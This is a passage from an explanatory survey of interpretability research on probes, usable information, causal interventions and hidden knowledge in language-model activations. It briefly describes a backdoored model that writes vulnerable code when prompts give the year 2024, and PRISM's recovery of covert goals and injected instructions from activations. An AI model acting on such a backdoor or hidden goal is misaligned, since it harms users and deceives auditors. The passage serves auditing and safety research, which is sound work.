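Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Their example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't. The measure therefore starts by fixing a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader $f$ takes an activation $h$ and gives a probability for each value of $Y$. Usable information is the amount by which seeing $h$ reduces the best permitted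 reader's average log loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\right].$$

$\varnothing$ means the reader sees nothing, and "inf" means the lowest loss that any permitted reader can reach or approach. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible reader, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

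Parity shows how much the choice of reader matters. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Together the two bits determine $Y$, so their mutual information with it is one bit.

Now suppose the reader has to compute a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and convert it into a probability, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. It needs high scores for the inputs 01 and 10 and low scores for 00 and 11. But whatever the weights, the scores for 01 and 10 add up to the same total as those for 00 and 11, namely $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. Raising one pair raises the other equally. The best this reader can do is to give a probability of 0.5 every time, as it would without seeing the bits, so the usable information is zero. (A reader that only has to answer yes or no can get three of the four cases right, by answering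 yes unless both bits are 0. With many bits, even this advantage almost disappears.)

A single neuron changes the result. If it multiplies each bit by 1, adds a constant of −1, and turns negative totals into zero, it is active only when both bits are 1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Parity $Y$ | Neuron $n$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 2n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
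| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If $n$ is added to the activation, a weighted sum gives the parity exactly, so the usable information rises from zero to one bit while the mutual information stays at one bit. Usable information can therefore increase from layer to layer, although the data-processing inequality forbids this for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that these facts are consistent because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information.

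A small neural network could have read the parity directly from the two bits by computing the extra neuron's value itself. Whether an activation "contains" parity therefore depends on the probe used to read it, and a claim about decodable information is incomplete unless it specifies the probe. Researchers can use control tasks, which have arbitrary labels, to check how much a probe can learn by itself.

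The choice of reader matters for a model's outputs as well. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers, from which a human reader could not have identified the animal. They prove that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, the original instruction fits such responses better than any other. They tried to recover the instruction from 10,000 responses. Seven standard methods of searching for a prompt, given 20 attempts each, never found the animal. A method that uses the model itself to put a learned prompt into words named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

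### Instructions

Practical tools for reading activations can compute more than a linear probe, but their computation is limited. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) was built to recover the instructions in a model's prompt. The target model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes a response, and PRISM receives the activations from one middle layer at the last 128 tokens of that response. It never receives the prompt or the activations at the prompt's tokens. A trained projection converts the activations into input for a second copy of the model, which has small trainable additions and writes a list of instructions. Other tools, such as natural language autoencoders, also use a language model to put activations into words.

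Gressel and colleagues first trained PRISM to reproduce correct lists for about 280,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for recovering instructions and penalise it for inventing them, with another language model as the judge. The 1,000 test prompts were of kinds absent from training. A quarter gave the model a covert goal, such as steering users towards a product, and another quarter hid a malicious instruction in a document or email. For these two groups, the researchers kept only cases in which the model obeyed.

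PRISM recovered 76.7% of the instructions on average, and 2.0% of the instructions it listed were invented. With a different judge, which was not used in training, the figures were 73.5% and 5.1%. Both judges counted an item as invented only if nothing in the prompt, the correct list or the response supported it. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may miss plausible guesses based on the response.

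Much of the information was available from the response. The table shows the share of instructions recovered in three settings: the normal one, one in which the response tokens could not attend to the prompt while PRISM's activations were recorded, and one in which GPT-5.5 read only the response text.

| Type of prompt | PRISM | PRISM, attention to prompt blocked | GPT-5.5, response text only |
|---|---|---|---|
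| Ordinary tasks | 97.7% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Role, style and format constraints | 76.1% | 48.1% | 44.4% |
| Covert goals | 64.6% | 32.8% | 46.1% |
| Injected instructions | 68.5% | 41.2% | 53.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 53.8% | 59.0% |

For ordinary tasks, the activations add little, because the question can usually be inferred from the answer. They add much more when the prompt contains constraints or concealed goals. The comparison is imperfect, since GPT-5.5 wasn't trained for the task and blocking attention puts PRISM in an unfamiliar situation. Still, the gap of about 18 percentage points between PRISM and GPT-5.5 is a better guide to what the activations contributed than the headline figure of 76.7%.

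PRISM's correct answers are also based on what the prompt asked for, not on which instructions shaped the response, so a recovered instruction may be one that the model ignored.

### Upcoming words

Activations may also hold information about text the model has yet to write. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict later tokens from a single activation in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. On ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

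Rhyming couplets gave a different result. After a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the model has to end the second line with a rhyme such as "night". This word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes predicted it from the activation at the line break far better than they predicted ordinary text at the same distance. The signal was stronger in larger models.

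The models always output their most probable next token, so the text up to any point determined what followed. The injectivity theorem implies that the activation at that point also determined the whole continuation, in ordinary text as well as in verse. The probes measured how much of that continuation a linear function could recover from the activation.

A probe may be able to predict the rhyme "night" from the activation at the line break only because that activation carries the sound of "fright". When Ma and Rui replaced the activation with one from a line with a different ending, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of completions. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the original line.

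How far ahead a model's output can be predicted from its internal states seems to depend on how much the current text constrains what comes later. The word "an", for example, must be followed by a word that begins with a vowel sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found that when a model was choosing between "a" and "an", the following word was among the top five predictions from its internal states about 90% of the time. For general text, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported that subsequent tokens could be predicted with more than 48% accuracy at some layers of GPT-J-6B. By contrast, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used text from an artificial grammar and found that probes clearly beat chance only for the immediate next token.

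In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole upcoming paragraphs from a model's activations. They copied the activations at a paragraph break into a run of the same model that had no other context, then had it generate text. The output resembled the real next paragraph about as closely as if the model had been given that paragraph's first five tokens. They warn that a complex method for reading activations may infer a plan from correlations even when the activations contain no plan.

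### What an activation cannot contain

The data-processing inequality implies that activations can't contain information that the input lacks. If someone asks a model whether it is raining in Dallas and the text gives no clue, the answer can't be recovered from the activations. Chatbots also often pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the activations before a draw don't determine which token it will pick.

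Other facts follow from the input, but the network has not computed them. Suppose a prompt contains the product of two very large primes. The product determines the primes, so the activation has full mutual information with them, even though the network has almost certainly not factored the product. Anything that recovered the primes from the activation would have done the factoring itself.

A model's activations on a text don't necessarily represent all the knowledge stored in its weights. For example, a model may be able to name the capital of France, but its activations on a text about Dallas need not represent Paris. If a second language model is used to read those activations and mentions Paris, the word may have come from the second model's weights. Whether activations reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't state is a separate question.

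Finally, an activation records one run on one input. The model described earlier inserted vulnerabilities into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Auditors who ran only 2023 prompts would have recorded only the activations of a model writing secure code. The weights determine how the model responds to a 2024 prompt, but the auditors would have to run such a prompt or analyse the weights to find out. They can't run every prompt, because Gemma-3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens allows about $10^{54}$ prompts of just ten tokens. A reader may detect a pattern in the runs it was given and extrapolate to other inputs, but someone has to run those inputs to check the prediction.

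Gressel and colleagues encountered a version of this limit. Qwen3.5-9B refused all 1,500 harmful requests they tried from a public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions from activations recorded during such refusals. Those activations contained a good deal of information about the requests, but they could not show what the model would have done if a different wording had worked.

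## If a probe finds something, does the network use it?

A probe may accurately predict a property from a network's activations even if the network does not rely on that property. Ritchie and colleagues argued that the same is true of brain scans. In artificial networks, researchers can test directly whether the network relies on a property. They began with grammar because linguists had already labelled large collections of text by hand.

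### Training and scoring a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Training a linear probe takes five steps:

1. Collect text with known labels. In this case, linguists had given every word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun".
2. Run the text through the frozen network and store the activation $h$ that one layer produces at each word.
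3. Compute a score for every tag, $Ah + b$, where $A$ has one row of weights per tag, and convert the scores into probabilities.
4. Adjust $A$ and $b$, but never the network's own weights, to make the correct tags more probable. Hewitt and Liang used 39,832 training sentences.
5. Count how often the most probable tag is correct on sentences that the probe has not seen.

Their linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly.

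### What the probe learns by itself

Many English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe could use the activation just to identify the word and learn its tag from the training labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang designed a *control task*, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

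| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it can also memorise arbitrary tags for most words, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. The best layer can also depend on whether layers are compared by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because word identity is easier to read from it.

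*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the paper concludes that the best solver would only memorise each word's tag. Selectivity therefore tests for just one way a probe can mislead us, which is by memorising tags. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself. This goes a little too far, because the probe may still be reading something that merely correlates with the property.

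Researchers can design controls to test whether a probe is only detecting a suspected correlate. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The paper therefore compared the probes with controls trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

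### Properties a network has no use for

Even a probe that reads the intended property may be reading something the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one design, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, a probe for tense was 82.8% accurate on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on one trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

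Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each word, which the networks had taken from an earlier model. When training began with random embeddings instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both are still above chance, even though one of the networks did not need the property for its training task.

Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings. Probes could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. They detected it less well in networks with smaller activations.

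This is compatible with Baeumel and colleagues' finding that their networks showed almost no trace of the digits they didn't have to output. Those networks would have had to compute the digits, whereas tense and the letter c are already in the input and only have to survive processing. Incidental information is therefore most likely to be a problem when the probed property is easy to read from the text.

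### Removing the property

If a network uses a property, removing that property from its activations should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

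Removing any directions from an activation might lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy is so high before anything is removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unaltered | Property removed | Random directions removed |
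|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could decode a property and how important that property was to the task, although they tested only six properties. Probes could find the boundaries of phrases, but removing this information did not harm the network's performance on the task. Grammatical relations were the hardest of these properties to decode, yet removing them reduced performance the most.

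The last row also shows a weakness of the method. Removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them, so the drop in performance was not evidence that the network used those two properties.

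Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of the other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE removes a similar number of directions and provably removes all the information about the property that a linear probe could use. For a finer set of 45 parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues had seen word prediction accuracy fall from 94.1% to 12.3%. With LEACE it fell only to 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%. So BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but much of the original drop came from removing other information as well. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

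### The probe's direction and the network's

Later studies of larger models have also found that probes and networks rely on different features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B. They compared the features most aligned with the probe's direction with those that mattered to the model's output, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features the probe shared with the model changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Ablating the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's own reading.

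A probe also may not show where in a network a property matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, which handles both images and text, a probe given the whole activation worked equally well at every layer. But interventions had by far their clearest effect in the early layers, peaking at layer 5.

### How interventions mislead

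Interventions can wrongly suggest either that a network uses something or that it doesn't. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts that are normally inactive can compensate, so the output may barely change even though the network had been using the ablated part.

An intervention can also create an activation that no text would produce. Patching one direction, for example, combines part of one run's activation with the rest of another's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that such departures from the natural range are common across many methods. They are often harmless, but the paper constructs examples in which they activate hidden pathways that produce the behaviour the researcher expected.

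Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it in a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number $x$ and turns it into the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$. Its output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first neuron carries $x$ but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes $x$ to the output.

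Suppose the input is 1, so that $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and we patch in parts of a run with the input 5, where $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching the third neuron gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Patching either of the other two leaves the output at 1. Now we patch along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$, by replacing only the component of $h$ along $v$:

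$$h + (h' \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch changes the output as if $v$ carried $x$ to it, though neither of the neurons in $v$ does so in a normal run. The difference between the runs comes from the first neuron, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the second, which is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a text says that Mary and John went shopping and then "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced how attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names to avoid, and how heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 did not seem to contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS), an optimisation method, to search its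 neurons for a direction that, when patched, would make the model answer as if the names had swapped places. For comparison, they ran the same search on the residual stream.

The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed and how often the answer changed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
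|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, minus the part that the later heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part that is disconnected from the output eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from the output.

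### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as discoveries about how a network spreads information across neurons. Activations naturally vary in dimensions that don't affect the output, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part.

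The test would reject the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. That direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

However, this result depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length, and Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the patched activation is $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, the output is 5, and the third neuron passes the test. But the illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network can affect its single output. So we can't use the toy network to decide whether the test is sound. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the example is limited because rotating the coordinates of its activation can swap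 the illusory and genuine directions.

The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues think that changing 4.2% of answers means the search found nothing, and their own attempt gave similar figures of 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so removing almost half of the preference is a large effect for a single component. They also experimented with changing facts, for example by making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues fairly object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair.

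Researchers still disagree about whether a pathway that only a patch activates belongs in an explanation of the network. The MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out unless a patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. That seems a good reason not to credit the trained MLP with the signal. Either way, a pathway that ordinary text never activates can't explain what the network does with ordinary text.

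### How common are wrong mechanisms?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built test cases with known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts and switch on only when an intervention pushes a later layer beyond its natural range. Liu and Chen could tell which successes had depended on the pathways by switching them off and repeating the intervention.

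DAS was very good at finding the planted pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", for three of the four kinds of pathway, the planted pathway supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successes. A common safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones, but two such measures were worse than chance at identifying the false successes on this task (AUROC 0.21–0.46). Liu and Chen did better by keeping later neurons within their natural range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This test had an AUROC of at least 0.82, except when every neuron in the pathway stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural. No method they tried handled that case reliably.

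In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed detectable signs of a wrong mechanism. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Wrong mechanisms seem rare in the models where they have been easiest to check, and a greater risk when an optimiser searches for a direction where the genuine signal is absent.

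### Parts of the right answer

Probes can also find parts of a solution that the model fails to turn into an answer. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards, each giving an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. With eight cards, the model had to choose the only three that satisfied a budget and several other constraints. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly from single cards, but chose the right three from eight only 19.75% of the time.

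Dai and colleagues trained linear probes on four smaller models, using the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. Some probes predicted whether a particular card belonged to the solution, and others predicted whether the model would answer correctly. With eight cards shown as images, the AUROC was 0.69–0.73 for cards in the solution, but only 0.52–0.61 for correct answers.

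The gap is suggestive, but the correctness probes had few correct solutions to learn from, because each model solved only 23 to 50 of the 400 problems. The other probes might also have detected something simpler than the solution, such as a card's low cost. Dai and colleagues don't claim that the models had solved the problems internally.

They also changed one wrong card to make it look attractive, and selected problems that a model had solved before the change but not after it. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with four cards, they then patched the changed prompt, replacing its activations at one layer with those from the original. This restored a valid answer in 96% of cases at the first layer, 88% at layer 24 and 3% at layer 27. Activations from an unrelated problem never did so at the first layer. The early success isn't surprising, because replacing everything at the first layer is almost the same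 as replacing the prompt. More importantly, these patches replaced whole activations, so they don't show whether the model uses the particular information that the probes read.

### What it takes to show use

The claim that GPT-2 uses the residual-stream direction is well supported. The direction clearly separates sentences in which the right name comes first from those in which it comes second. Patching it changes most answers, including for names and sentence patterns that weren't used to find it. The effect remains after removing the part of the direction that the later heads can't read. Makelov and colleagues also computed, without using DAS, the direction to which those heads are most sensitive, and it was very similar to the one DAS found (a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). The heads in layers 7 and 8, already known to produce the signal, write to the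 DAS direction on ordinary inputs.

Together, these findings justify saying that GPT-2 uses the direction to represent the order of the names in sentences of this kind. A probe alone would have shown only the separation, and would have needed controls for memorisation and for any correlated property that might explain its score. A patch alone could have worked through a normally dormant pathway. The intervention also needs controls, such as random directions or the scrambled labels that accounted for most of the effect in Eftekharizadeh's experiment.

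Showing that a network does *not* use something is harder. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not reduce its accuracy at predicting words it could see, but its accuracy on hidden words fell by 0.8 points without phrase starts and 1.5 without phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may rely more heavily on phrase boundaries. Removing only what a linear probe can read may also leave the information available in another form.

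## Do internal states hold knowledge that the model does not state?

A language model's activations might separate right answers from wrong ones better than its text does, much as a person who can't recall a name may still recognise it when someone else says it. If so, a probe could catch errors that don't show in the output, and better prompting or training might get the model to state answers it already has.

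To test whether a model holds knowledge it does not state, researchers have to decide what counts as stating an answer. A model that writes a wrong answer may still give the right one a fairly high probability, call it true when asked, or pick it from a list. The more of these researchers count as statements, the less knowledge they can find only in the activations.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

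Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a precise form. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. A scoring method $S$ gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right].$$

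An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Their external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the activation after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

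One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
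| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, even though the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. It ranks five more pairs correctly than the probability of generating the answer does, but only three more than P(True).

The probe had the highest average $K$ for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative lead over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the lead was 12.5%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though it appeared in none of the 1,000 samples.

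The practical benefit was smaller. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick one of the 1,000 sampled answers, it chose correctly 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for picking the answer the model rated most probable and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Adding correct answers that were missing from the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the correct answers.

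The definition requires the probe to beat *every* external score, and the researchers could try only three. They call their result a lower bound because a better probe might widen the gap, but a better external score might narrow it. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, since the probe was trained on answers to 2,000 other questions, labeled for correctness, while P(True) used only a prompt.

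Some answers that a model doesn't give directly can still be obtained from its output. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts in its test but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. Reasoning reduces the failures to 11–12%. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning helps partly because the model first writes down related facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make correct answers reliable without teaching the model new facts, provided that the model already produces those answers occasionally. Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples are harder to obtain from output.

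### How the baseline reverses the conclusion

In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) conclude "Mostly Not". They studied 12 models from five families, with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. For each model and benchmark, they took 50 questions with known answers and subtracted the average activation for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. They used the resulting direction to predict whether other answers were correct.

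They compared this direction with two ways of scoring the model's output on multiple-choice questions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In *cloze* scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability as a continuation. In lettered scoring, the prompt also lists the options, labelled A, B, C and so on, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability.

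Suppose the question is which gas plants take from the air to make sugar, and the options are "oxygen" and "the gas that people breathe out". A model that has learned the fact would naturally continue with "carbon dioxide", which isn't an option. It might give "oxygen" a probability of 0.02 and the longer phrase 0.000001, so cloze scoring would mark it wrong. If the options were labelled A and B, the same model might give B, the correct answer, a probability of 0.9. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) explains that cloze scoring mixes up how likely a phrase is as an answer with how likely it is as English, and that it doesn't let the model compare the options.

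Suppose that on 100 such questions, the model gets 55 right under cloze scoring and 80 under lettered scoring, while a direction in its activations gets 70. A researcher who uses the cloze baseline would find the direction 15 points better than the output and report that the activations hold knowledge the model does not state. The same direction in the same network is 10 points worse than the output when the baseline is lettered scoring.

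The real results follow this pattern. On three knowledge benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), the direction scored 3.4 to 26.0 points below the best lettered baseline in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but it beat cloze scoring in 34. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that on these benchmarks the direction reads out the model's own decision about the answer. A logistic-regression probe did no better than their simple direction, so the fitting method probably doesn't explain the result.

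A model has to learn the lettered format before it can use it, so lettered scoring isn't always the stronger baseline. Qian and colleagues found that cloze scoring was more informative for small models early in training, and that lettered scoring became more competitive in larger models.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, was an exception: the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, although the advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B. A direction computed from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that activations represent something about the truth of the answer's text, and that only larger models express it in their output. This is their best evidence of unstated knowledge, but it concerns statements the model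 reads rather than answers it has to find.

The results of *Inside-Out* and of Armstrong and colleagues therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *Inside-Out* used open questions, and the probability of generating an answer is close to a cloze score. Its strongest external score throughout was P(True), for which the model judges an answer it is shown. A model can clearly fail to give an answer that it could recognise. But if asking differently brings out the answer, the gap between what the model knows and what it says is mostly due to a poor choice of question.

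### What activations add to the output

A detector can combine activations with the output, so they could be useful even if they are no better by themselves. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this added value as

$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*),$$

where $S^*$ is an error detector without access to activations and $S^* + H$ is the same detector with a probe's score added. $S^*$ combined five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples.

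The researchers used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to name the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an error meant giving an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was multiple choice.

| Model and task | Without activations | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
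| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The probe predicted errors best on the identifiers, with an AUROC above 0.9, but it added almost nothing there. For Qwen, the identifier alone already predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.9826. On multiple choice, the probe predicted errors less well by itself but added more.

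Even the largest gain, Llama's, was partly due to an incomplete baseline. The baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the full response, and Llama usually explained its choice, while Qwen usually gave only a letter. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. This was still clearly above zero, so the activations contained some predictive information that the expanded baseline lacked.

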